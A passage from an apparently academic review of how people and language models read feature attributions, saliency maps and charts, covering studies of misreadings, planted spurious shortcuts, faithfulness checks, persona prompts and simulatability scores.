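| Background knowledge in place of the evidence | "Account balance mattered most, as it usually does in lending." | Loan length has the higher score. |
| Unsupported causal claim | "With a shorter loan, this applicant would be less likely to default." | The score describes the model's prediction, not what makes people default. |

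Misread values and signs are the easiest errors to catch automatically. The scatterplot failures in Seto and colleagues' test are of this kind. These failures may disappear when the model receives the scores as numbers, but it can still miscopy a number or drop a minus sign.

Invented causes are harder to spot because they can be true. Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, used the language model Mistral 7B to explain predictions about who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. In their sample explanation, a passenger was likely to survive because she was a woman travelling in first class, "which historically had a higher survival rate". The claim about survival rates is true, but it doesn't come from the SHAP scores, which show only that sex and class raised the prediction. The language model added the reason. Zeng and Zhu wanted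 explanations of which features were most influential and why. SHAP scores don't show why, so a request like theirs encourages the language model to make up a reason.

The clearest evidence that background knowledge can override what a chart shows comes from Lee and colleagues, who wrote 48 questions about charts that contradict well-known facts. In one, the chart swaps the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, and the reader must say which planet has the larger diameter. GPT-5.5 followed the chart in 49% of its answers and gave the real-world fact in 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chart in 91% and gave the fact in 6%. Thirty people answered the same questions, and all of them favored the chart's answers overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better than the people, who chose the chart's answer 61% of the time.

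A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model misread the chart or overrode it. To find out, Lee and colleagues replaced the names on the charts with neutral placeholders. GPT-5.5 then chose the chart's answer 75% of the time, up from 49%, so it could read many of the charts it had overridden. The same control would work for feature attributions. If a model ranks "feature A" and "feature B" correctly but gets the order wrong when they are called "loan length" and "account balance", its prior associations about lending are interfering.

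Telling a model to trust the chart doesn't always help. On one question about company revenues, GPT-5.5 normally followed the chart in 97% of its answers, but in only 29% when the prompt told it to treat the chart as the truth. Asking for a description of the chart first may work better. Two of the Qwen models followed the chart more often when told to prioritize known facts, apparently because they wrote more and described the chart before choosing an answer. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting available for each model, so a higher setting might reduce the problem.

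A language model that expects a classifier to recognise wolves by their faces may report that it did, even when the saliency map highlights the snow. People can make the same error, as did the participant who doubted that a full stop marked in red could be important. Testing readers only on sensible attributions would hide this error in both groups, because a reader who ignores the scores and guesses from general knowledge will often be right.

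A correct reading of an attribution can still lead to an unsupported causal claim. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a SHAP score of +0.08 for the number of holidays, which they describe as an upcoming holiday slightly increasing expected consumption. This is accurate about the forecast, but a homeowner could easily take it to mean that holidays make the household use more electricity. The forecasting model may have picked up on holidays because many of them fall in winter, when people use more heating, and the score would look the same either way. Comparing the text with the SHAP scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the feature, sign and size are all correct, so someone has to check whether each sentence is about the prediction or about the world.

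### Acting on a reading

A language model can sometimes correctly accept or reject a prediction without using the explanation, for example by working out the answer from the input alone. This shortcut is harder when the task requires the model to find faults in the explanation itself.

Seto and colleagues tested three models on 2,855 misleading charts and 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading element. They gave the models a list of possible faults with definitions and asked which ones each chart had. All three were often wrong. On the 285 corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 faults, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, or about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 per chart. Some of these reported faults may have been fair, since the most common was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have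 raised fewer false alarms.

Opus 4.5 did best at finding faults, although it had the lowest score on the chart-reading test. Even allowing for the marking problem, a model that scores well at reading values may still misjudge whether a chart is misleading. This matters for SHAP plots and heatmaps, where a log-odds axis or a poorly chosen colour cut-off can mislead someone who reads every value correctly. A test of an LLM judge for such plots should also include some without faults, because otherwise a judge that flags every plot will appear to have caught every fault.

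## Choosing the explanations and giving both readers the same task

Researchers need a correct answer to score each reading against. For a feature attribution, that answer could be what the display shows or what the task model relied on, and these differ whenever the attribution is unfaithful. People and language models also need the same information and the same question, or a difference in their scores may come from the procedure.

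### What counts as a correct reading

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer given a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's text tag in the image. A saliency map for this network is faithful if it highlights the tag and unfaithful if it highlights the joint. The engineer can read either map correctly or incorrectly, which gives four combinations.

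| Map | Her reading | Her belief about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful (highlights the tag) | Correct: "the tag" | True |
| Faithful (highlights the tag) | Incorrect: "the edge of the bone" | False |
| Unfaithful (highlights the joint) | Correct: "the joint" | False |
| Unfaithful (highlights the joint) | Incorrect: "the tag" | True, by luck |

If she reads the unfaithful map accurately, she will form a false belief, and it will reassure her because the joint is where a doctor would look. More skill wouldn't help, because nothing in the map shows that it is unfaithful. Someone who distrusts hospital tags in general might misread the same map and be right by luck.

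It is better to ask readers two questions: which region the map highlights most strongly, and whether the network would change its answer if someone covered the tag. The first measures reading skill. The second measures whether the reader and the map together produce a true belief about the network, and a test of that should include unfaithful maps about as often as readers would meet them in practice. If researchers score only the second, they will mark down the careful reader and reward the lucky one, and if they score only the first, they won't notice that the careful reader would approve a defective network.

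Some questions can't be answered from the display. The credit applicant's chart can't show how far the predicted risk would fall without loan length, because two different models produce the same bars. A reader who gets this question wrong hasn't misread the chart, so questions like it are useful only if "the chart doesn't show that" is a possible answer.

A map also answers a particular question, which its caption often leaves out. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts these questions by whether they concern one class ("Why husky?") or a contrast ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a narrow class or a broad group ("Why dog?"). Highlighted fur texture may explain why a network predicted husky rather than shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it predicted dog rather than cat. Most saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, address "Why husky?".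 A reader who takes such a map as a contrast will draw the wrong conclusion even though they describe the highlighted pixels correctly.

The usual tests of faithfulness have the same problem, because they track only one class's score as they remove the highlighted pixels. Suppose that covering a dog's ears lowers the probability of husky from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of shih-tzu from 0.3 to 0.1. Such a test would count the ears as important for husky, although the gap between the two breeds is still 0.3. For contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues therefore track the gap while removing between 10% and 90% of the image. In a comparison of readers, the simplest remedy is to state the question above every map, in the same words for people and language models.

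### Building task models with known answers

Researchers get the most complete answers from a task model they write themselves, such as the credit model with its four known outputs, because they can calculate its output for any applicant after any change. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues that used synthetic tasks of this kind to test saliency methods and found that the methods often highlighted irrelevant features even in simple settings. But invented functions give readers little chance to use what they know. A radiologist has no advantage on them, and a study that used only these functions would miss the cases where background knowledge helps or misleads a reader.

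Planted shortcuts are closer to real use. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and identify dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, the tag appeared on the X-rays of children before puberty.

Planting a shortcut signal doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, so they measured each network's reliance with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had not assigned to the target class, added the signal, and calculated the percentage that the network then assigned to that class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 85%, and as normal if its score was below 10% for every signal and class.

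This gave Adebayo and colleagues pairs of networks in which one relied on a planted signal and the other ignored it, and the maps often didn't show which network was which. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, using a similarity measure on which two random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 is high. For dog breeds with an added tag, maps of the networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the attribution method. Maps of the normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.73 and 0.81. With plain gradients, the simplest method, the network that ignored the tag had the higher score.

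A reader who sees a highlighted tag in such a map and reports that the network depends on it has read the map correctly. Before using planted shortcuts to compare readers, researchers should therefore check that the maps of the two networks differ visibly. If they don't, people and language models will both do badly because of the saliency method, and the result will look as if they read maps equally well.

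The blurred background was harder still to detect, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap can show which part of an image mattered but not which property of that part, so a reader who sees a highlighted background has no particular reason to think of blur.

These findings cover a few methods tested on images, and researchers disagree about how far they extend. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply to this work, compares networks with and without shortcuts in another way and concludes that some explanations may be effective at exposing a shortcut nobody has named in advance.

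### Regions marked by experts

Medical studies usually check saliency maps against outlines drawn by doctors. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) tested seven saliency methods this way. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. The researchers turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping the pixels above a cut-off.

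They scored the outlines by overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the single strongest point falls inside the correct outline. The two measures can give very different results. One heatmap for fluid around a lung had an overlap of 0.078 but still counted as a hit, while one radiologist's outline had an overlap of 0.682 and counted as a miss.

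Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but fell well short of the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, its average overlap was 26.6% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. On two of the ten findings, however, it matched the correct outlines better than the second group of radiologists did.

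The most puzzling result was for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Grad-CAM's strongest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues note that either the network or the saliency method could cause such a failure. The network may recognise patients with devices by something else in the image, in which case the map could be right.

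Overlap can't show whether a map is faithful, because the expert's outline marks the finding and the network may have used other evidence. If an expert outlined the wolves in the photographs from earlier, a faithful map that highlighted the snow would score low. High overlap can also mislead, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the chest would score fairly well on enlarged hearts, whatever the network was doing. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, list three possible reasons why human and machine regions differ: the network uses unsuitable areas, the explanation method misreports which areas it uses, or the people are wrong about which areas matter. Overlap mostly measures plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to an expert.

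Researchers still rely on it. *MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 chest X-ray study, compares saliency methods by their hit rates on the outlines that Saporta and colleagues collected. Clinicians rated 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, another X-ray classifier, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review couldn't show whether the maps would have alerted anyone to a mistake.

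### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion tests whether a region affects the output by hiding it. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used it to audit the attention heatmaps of its task models, which are vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the researchers covered one patch at a time with grey, usually on a 16 by 16 grid, and recorded how much the model's margin in favour of its answer shrank. The 256 results form a second map, which shows where hiding a patch affected that margin.

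A faithful heatmap should resemble this second map. In three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, and in Qwen3-VL it was −0.12. On another set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. It is therefore safer to conclude that attention was nearly unrelated to how much a patch mattered than that patches with more attention mattered less.

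A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when the researchers took the X-ray away. Since covering a patch hardly changed its answers, the correlation describes very small effects. Studies that test language models as readers of heatmaps should likewise leave out the heatmap on some trials, because a model whose answers stay the same is not reading it.

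Sadanandan and Behzadan also show why overlap can't be judged good or bad without misplaced boxes as controls. In the basic version of MedGemma, the strongest attention covered 3.7% of a radiologist's box, 4.2% of boxes shifted to the side, and 5.2% of boxes placed far away.

Another of their headline figures shows the same need. No heatmap from a vision-language model put more than 22% of its total strength inside the radiologists' outlines, but one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers used as positive controls scored only 20.9%. Many findings are small and heatmaps are coarse, so even a useful map may score low. The occlusion results are stronger evidence against the heatmaps, though Sadanandan and Behzadan give no matching correlations for the classifiers, which would have shown how high a good map can score.

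Occlusion has its own weaknesses as an answer key. A grey square is unlike anything in a normal X-ray, so the model may react to the square itself. The researchers partially checked for this by blurring the region instead. With CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model, blurring the radiologist's box had an even larger effect than greying it out, so the grey colour wasn't responsible for the effect. Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice, because hiding a sign in one lung may not change the model's output if the other lung shows the same sign.

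A sensible set of items for comparing readers would draw on several of these sources. Planted shortcuts show most clearly what the network uses. Occlusion can confirm that each map is faithful before any reader sees it, and experts' outlines can then help identify maps that are faithful but look wrong. Readers' answers on those maps show whether they are looking at the evidence or reporting what they expect.

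### Matching what the readers get

The most obvious mismatch is format. Many studies, including some that use language models in place of participants, give the models text where people saw pictures. Numbers help the model on questions about exact values and signs, but they can also put it at a disadvantage. For example, listing the 196 cells of a Grad-CAM map loses the arrangement that lets a person see at once that the red patch lies beside the dog. Studies can fix this by giving both readers both formats, since people can read a table of scores too. If the model no longer outperforms people when it has to read the picture, its advantage came from the format.

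Background information can affect readers' judgments as much as the map does. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on shortcuts. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

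For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating without explanations was 4. Heatmaps from SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages over noisy copies of the image, lowered it to 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not people had a warning. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had the warning and also saw scores for how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts. The warning also had a drawback, because it lowered the median rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3 among people without explanations.

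A prompt for a language model can easily contain such a warning by accident. For example, "Check whether the model relies on irrelevant features" reveals the purpose of the test. If the language model gets that instruction while the people in the study are only told to "describe what the model looked at", the language model will seem better at spotting shortcuts and perhaps more suspicious of sound models. Both readers should get the same information about the task model, including its accuracy and likely faults.

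Practice can also differ between the two readers. People often get a few trial items with feedback, while a language model gets a single prompt with none. Researchers can make up for this by putting the same items and their correct answers into the prompt. The order of conditions also matters. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter, but they had already seen the images once, so part of the gain may come from memory. A language model that starts afresh with each image has no such memory, so a fixed order would make heatmaps seem more useful to people than to models. Showing half the images with heatmaps first would separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect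 of memory.

Time limits usually put people at a disadvantage, because an instruction to answer quickly pushes them towards a first impression, while a language model may write pages of reasoning before answering. Seconds can't be converted exactly into reasoning steps. To find out how well each reader can do, a study should give people no deadline and run the model at a high reasoning setting. To imitate a busy clinic, it should limit both and report the limits.

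The same wording can give people and language models different tasks. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) reviews evidence that small changes in wording, even typing errors, can alter a model's answers when people would hardly notice them. In one set of reasoning problems, adding "let's think step by step" helped the models but not the people. Unexplained jargon, on the other hand, can cause difficulty for people. Researchers can write several versions of each question, give every version to both readers and report how much the scores vary. They should also put equal effort into the model's prompt and the people's instructions, because refining the prompt until the model does well while giving people a first draft would favour the model.

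The last condition is whether readers can see the original input. A radiologist with the full X-ray may find the lesion without looking at the heatmap, and a language model with the full review may judge its tone from the words alone. Müller and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people classified whole images no better with saliency maps than without them, and did equally well when the maps highlighted irrelevant areas. In such a test, the reader who knows more about dogs or lungs will score higher, so the researchers will have compared subject knowledge instead of skill at reading maps. Both readers should see the input or neither should. If they do see it, the study also needs a no-explanation baseline and shuffled explanations to show how much of the score depends on the map. For tables, replacing feature names with neutral labels also limits how much readers can rely on subject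 knowledge.

### The same image segments for people and a network

Müller and colleagues came closer than most to giving people and a machine the same material. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but the most important 5% of each. They chose that 5% in four ways. Two relied on 25 earlier participants, using either where they had looked while classifying the photograph or the areas they had outlined as relevant. The other two used Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. Both explained the same ResNet, which was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

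In the first experiment, 24 people saw a word such as "desert" and then a segment, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. When they didn't match, the segment could come from any of the other five classes. This made many items too easy, because a participant who couldn't recognise a dark square as a computer monitor could still tell that it didn't come from a desert. So in the second experiment, with 24 new people, the wrong word always came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers then gave the same segments to the network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the network and for the people in the second experiment.

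| Source of the visible 5% | People: objects | People: indoor scenes | People: landscapes | Network: objects | Network: indoor scenes | Network: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 96.0 | 93.8 | 87.1 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| What people outlined | 95.8 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.0 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| XRAI | 92.5 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The people's columns are not comparable with the network's. People accepted or rejected one word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network chose among 365 classes and was counted as right if the correct class was in its top five, so guessing would be right about 1.4% of the time. People had also practised on 20 complete photographs with feedback. The network had learned from a huge collection of ordinary photographs, which would have done little to prepare it for images that are 95%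 black.

Each reader's results can be compared across the different sources. On objects, both people and the network did worse with Grad-CAM than with XRAI. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and leave the more recognisable top hidden. On landscapes, both did worse with XRAI, although the network recognised only three of 20 photographs with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. People did almost equally well with segments from eye movements and from outlines, while the network recognised 7 of 20 objects from eye movements and 16 from outlines. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with eye-movement segments because they consist of scattered blobs, which people easily ignore.

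The network got better at indoor scenes as the visible area grew from 5% towards 50%. From about 25% onwards, it did best with XRAI, the source that people had found hardest for those scenes at 5%. Testing only one segment size could therefore give a misleading ranking of explanation methods for one of the readers.

The experiments show that an explanation that suits one reader may not suit another, even when both see the same pixels. They don't show how language models read saliency maps, because the machine reader was an image classifier, which can't follow instructions or reason about what a visible patch means. It was also the network that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining. Testing it this way is closer to testing sufficiency, the faithfulness measure that keeps only the top-scoring features, than to testing how well it reads an explanation.

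The people could also do the task without forming any belief about the network, because they only had to recognise a scene. A patch with plates on a table reveals the answer "dining room" without revealing anything about how the network works. This is label leakage, where the explanation helps the reader by exposing the answer. Müller and colleagues also had no baseline without explanations, since removing the black mask would have made the task trivial. They say that their results can't show whether saliency maps are useful.

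A multimodal language model could do almost the same task as the people. It would get the same word, the same blacked-out photograph and a choice between "match" and "no match", with the 20 practice photographs and their answers in the prompt. New photographs would be better, because the model may have seen the originals, which come from a public collection. To make the task a test of reading, researchers would also ask both readers about the network itself, such as whether it would still answer "windmill" if someone covered the visible patch. They could check the answers by running the network.

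### What a persona prompt can stand for

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a radiologist with ten years of experience. Using one to match the model to the human readers changes its instructions but not its training, so a model told to answer as a radiologist gains no experience of X-rays. If the prompt asks for a layperson, the model still has whatever it has learned about SHAP and has to predict which mistakes a layperson would make.

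Lin's paper, later published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, sets out the main objections to replacing people with models. One is that a model doesn't behave like the average person, because its developers train it to be accurate and helpful. Researchers who study human readers often want to measure error and bias. GPT-4, for instance, did better than people on some well-known puzzles designed to catch faulty intuition.

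Identity labels cause another problem. Lin cites findings that models asked to speak for marginalised groups describe them as outsiders would and make their members sound more alike than they are. I2SC's *Why should we be careful when using LLMs as human participants?* (2025) traces this to the way developers currently train the models. The research concerns demographic groups, so it doesn't prove that a model prompted to act as a radiologist would also produce a caricature. But radiologists also differ from one another, and 100 answers from one model with one persona would measure the model's consistency rather than the variation among radiologists. Lin recommends describing a person's situation more fully instead of relying on labels alone. For a heatmap reader, the prompt could state which charts the person has used before and what they know about the explanation method.

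Even when a model is given a detailed persona, the only way to find out whether it answers as radiologists do is to ask radiologists, which removes much of the reason for using the model. Success on one task also does not automatically carry over to the next. *Validating language models as study participants*, a 2026 blog post, criticises papers that reproduce some human results with a model and then recommend it for the whole field. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) similarly consider human subjects indispensable to moral psychology in several ways.

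These objections apply to claims about people and have much less force when the claim is about the language model. If a hospital plans to have a model describe heatmaps to patients, or a company uses one as an LLM judge, it is useful to know how well the model reads heatmaps, whether or not it reads them as people do. Xie and Qiu (2026), in *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models*, also distinguish between models as simulators of participants and models as non-human agents studied in their own right. A study of the second kind needs no persona, and it uses its human participants as a standard of comparison without asking the model to imitate them.

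Such a study can still include a persona as one of its conditions. Researchers could give the model the same maps with no persona, with a radiologist persona and with a lay persona. If the radiologist persona changes the model's vocabulary but not its answers, it hasn't made the model better at reading the maps. If the lay persona makes more errors, the researchers can check whether lay readers make the same ones. For example, people shown shaded sentences have a word-length bias, so a lay persona without that bias imitates them poorly, even if its answers sound naive.

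Matching errors would be better evidence of similarity than matching scores, but they still wouldn't show that the model reaches its answers as people do. *Six Fallacies* distinguishes functional equivalence, where outputs agree, from mechanistic equivalence, where the processes agree. For example, a person may overrate a long word because it has a larger patch of colour behind it, while a model may do so because long words carry more meaning in the texts it learned from. Changing the size of the patch without changing the word would help tell these explanations apart.

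## Scoring readers by how well they predict the task model

A reader who understands how a model works should be better at predicting its outputs, so researchers can score readers on their predictions without having to decide what counts as a good description of a heatmap. The correct answer is whatever the task model outputs, even when the task model is wrong. But a reader who can do the task well can often predict the model's output without using the explanation, and language models do most of the standard tasks very well.

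### The simulatability score

Simulatability, as a score, is a reader's accuracy with the explanation minus the reader's accuracy without it:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{\text{with}} = y_i\bigr] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{\text{without}} = y_i\bigr]$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the task model's output on question *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the reader's prediction of it, and each bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A reader who correctly predicts 60 of 100 outputs without explanations and 70 with them gains 10 points. Some papers use "simulatability" for the accuracy alone, so a reported score of 0.7 may be an accuracy with no baseline subtracted.

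The usual protocol has two phases. In the first, the reader sees an original input, the task model's output for it and a follow-up input, and predicts the output for the follow-up. In the second, the reader gets the same material plus an explanation of the original output. For the credit model, the original input could be the applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.9, and the follow-up the same applicant with a shorter loan. The explanation must cover only the original, because a waterfall plot for the follow-up would show the final output and the reader could copy it.

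This version is called counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the reader studies a set of examples and then predicts the output for new, unrelated inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human study of both with a full set of controls. They kept the explained examples separate from the test questions, measured accuracy without explanations first, balanced the task model's correct and wrong predictions, and required an answer to every question. LIME raised the accuracy of their 32 undergraduates by 11.25 points on a table of personal incomes, but by only 1 point on film reviews, with a margin of error of about nine points. Because the same people answered without explanations and then with them, practice could also have raised their scores. But the other four methods added only 0.3 to 5.3 points on the table, which suggests that practice alone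 didn't add much.

### Sentences, single words and fluent rewrites

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the two-phase protocol to test attributions put into words. The task models, three small language models, answered questions about a Wikipedia passage or replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. An attribution method altered parts of the passage and scored each sentence and word by the effect on the model's answer. Hong and Roth inserted the top-scoring sentence or word into a fixed phrase, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the evidence as fluent prose.

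The reader, GPT-5-mini, predicted each task model's answers on 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the task model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
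| Top sentence plus top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Task model's own justification, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Task model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words had almost no effect on average. For Llama, they corrected 58 predictions and made 62 correct ones wrong, while the top sentence corrected 265 and made 61 wrong. The fluent rewrites were nearly as long as the sentence explanations but added only about 2 points, so fluency did not substitute for content.

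It is less clear that the sentences taught GPT-5-mini anything about the task models. According to the paper's description of the method, the reader sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini didn't have the passage, any sentence from it could help, because it might contain the answer to the second question.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The first question is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The top sentence says that Arthur Woolf did, and that in 1804 he had invented a way to reduce heating and cooling. The fluent rewrite keeps the patent but drops the 1804 invention. A reader without the passage could answer a follow-up question about 1804 from the original sentence but not from the rewrite.

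Hong and Roth compared the top sentences with random ones. For Llama, random sentences added 4.5 points and the top sentences added 16.9, so the choice of sentence clearly mattered. They conclude that the top sentence carries information specific to the attribution, but its text alone could also be more useful to the reader. The dataset includes unanswerable questions written to resemble answerable ones, so two questions about a passage may well concern the same sentence. Giving the reader the whole passage in both phases would remove this doubt.

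In another check, they gave GPT-5-mini one task model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's own reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama, while Qwen's reasoning added 22.8 and Mistral's 19.0. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the question or passage that would help predict any competent model. The same swap would be a good control for attributions. If an attribution from another task model helps just as much, the reader hasn't learned anything specific to the model being predicted.

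The size of the gain also depends heavily on the reader. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the reader, the top sentence added 3.9 points for Llama instead of 16.9. Given the top sentence, the two readers made the same prediction on 28.6% of the questions.

Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate each task model's answers, with or without its explanations. Adding the top sentences to the training changed the students' accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. This experiment tests what a model can learn from explanations during training, so its result could differ from the main result for many reasons, perhaps including that the students had the passage when they answered.

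### People and language models on the same questions

In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth gave people and language models the same kind of prediction task. They used self-explanations, which are a task model's own written reasons for its answer. These are not feature attributions, so the results provide little evidence of how well anyone reads a SHAP plot. They are more useful for showing how a comparison between people and language models can go wrong.

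The original questions were yes/no, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and the researchers made follow-ups in seven ways, such as replacing a word, adding background facts or changing "all" to "some". Twenty-eight students predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% on 100 questions of each type, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

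The language models seemed to benefit far more. Across all task models and questions, explanations added about 30 points to the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 to that of GPT-4.1. But people had to answer yes or no every time, while the language models could say they couldn't guess, which the researchers counted as wrong. A language model could therefore raise its score just by guessing more often.

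On one set of questions about GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 44.2% of the time without explanations and 77.2% of the time with them. Its overall accuracy rose by 30 points, from 35.8% to 65.9%, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 80.8% to 85.4%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its expected accuracy would have been about 64% without explanations and 77% with them. Under the rule that applied to people, the gain would have been about 14 points.

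Even this wouldn't be a fair comparison with the students' 2 points, because the students answered only some of the questions. A fair comparison would have both readers answer every question in the same set.

The choice of follow-ups also affects readers' scores. When the researchers added background facts to a question, the task models changed their answers only about 35% of the time, so a reader who always predicted the original answer would have been right about 65% of the time without understanding the model. Both people and language models can use this strategy, so a study should report its accuracy or choose follow-ups so that the task model changes its answer on half of them.

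### When the reader can do the task without the explanation

Studies with people are slow and expensive, which is why researchers want language models to make the predictions. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They tested concept-based explanations, which describe patterns inside the task model, often as lists of related words, and state how much each pattern counts towards a class. The reader gets a description of the task, then examples with the task model's predictions and explanations, and finally new texts without explanations. (Researchers also score descriptions of single neurons by how well a reader can predict the neuron's activity from them.)

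In a follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can do well on this test while making little use of the explanations. They repeated the experiment with four language models as readers and six text-classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies sorted by profession. They also tested attributions and written rationales alongside the concept explanations. Prompts with examples showed the reader 20 texts with the task model's predictions, and the reader then predicted its labels for 20 new ones. The task model was wrong on half of the 40 texts.

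Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4 had average accuracy between 0.64 and 0.68 with every type of prompt. Concept explanations generally added one to three points. Of these three models, only Qwen showed a statistically significant difference with attributions, and none was reliably helped by rationales. The fourth reader, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every type of explanation, and significantly worse with attributions.

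The measure also couldn't separate good attribution methods from bad ones. LIME ranked first of the ten methods that Poché and colleagues compared, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 points. None of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically significant.

Explanations had so little effect because readers could often predict the task model without them. The simplest prompt described the task and named the classes, but included no examples, task model predictions or explanations. Readers given this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

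To see what such a score means, let *a* be the share of the task model's correct predictions that the reader matches, and *e* the share of its errors that the reader matches. Because half of the cases are errors, the score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}e$$

A reader who always gives the true label matches every correct prediction and none of the errors, so *a* = 1, *e* = 0 and the score is 0.5. To score 0.7, a reader needs *a* + *e* = 1.4. Since *a* can't exceed 1, the reader has to match at least 40% of the errors. A reader who matches only 90% of the correct predictions has to match half of the errors.

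These readers had no information about the task model, so they most likely matched its errors because different models find the same texts confusing. If a surgeon's biography mostly describes general medical work, both the task model and the reader may label it "physician". Mistakes in the dataset's labels would have the same effect, because two models that classify a mislabelled text correctly would both be counted as wrong. Including more errors therefore makes it harder to score well by solving the task, but readers who know nothing about the task model could still score well.

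On the IMDB film reviews, the readers mostly gave the true label rather than predicting the task model's output, so explanations had little chance to help. With only the class names, every reader agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time. Across all types of prompt, they agreed with the task model 45% to 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from always giving the true label.

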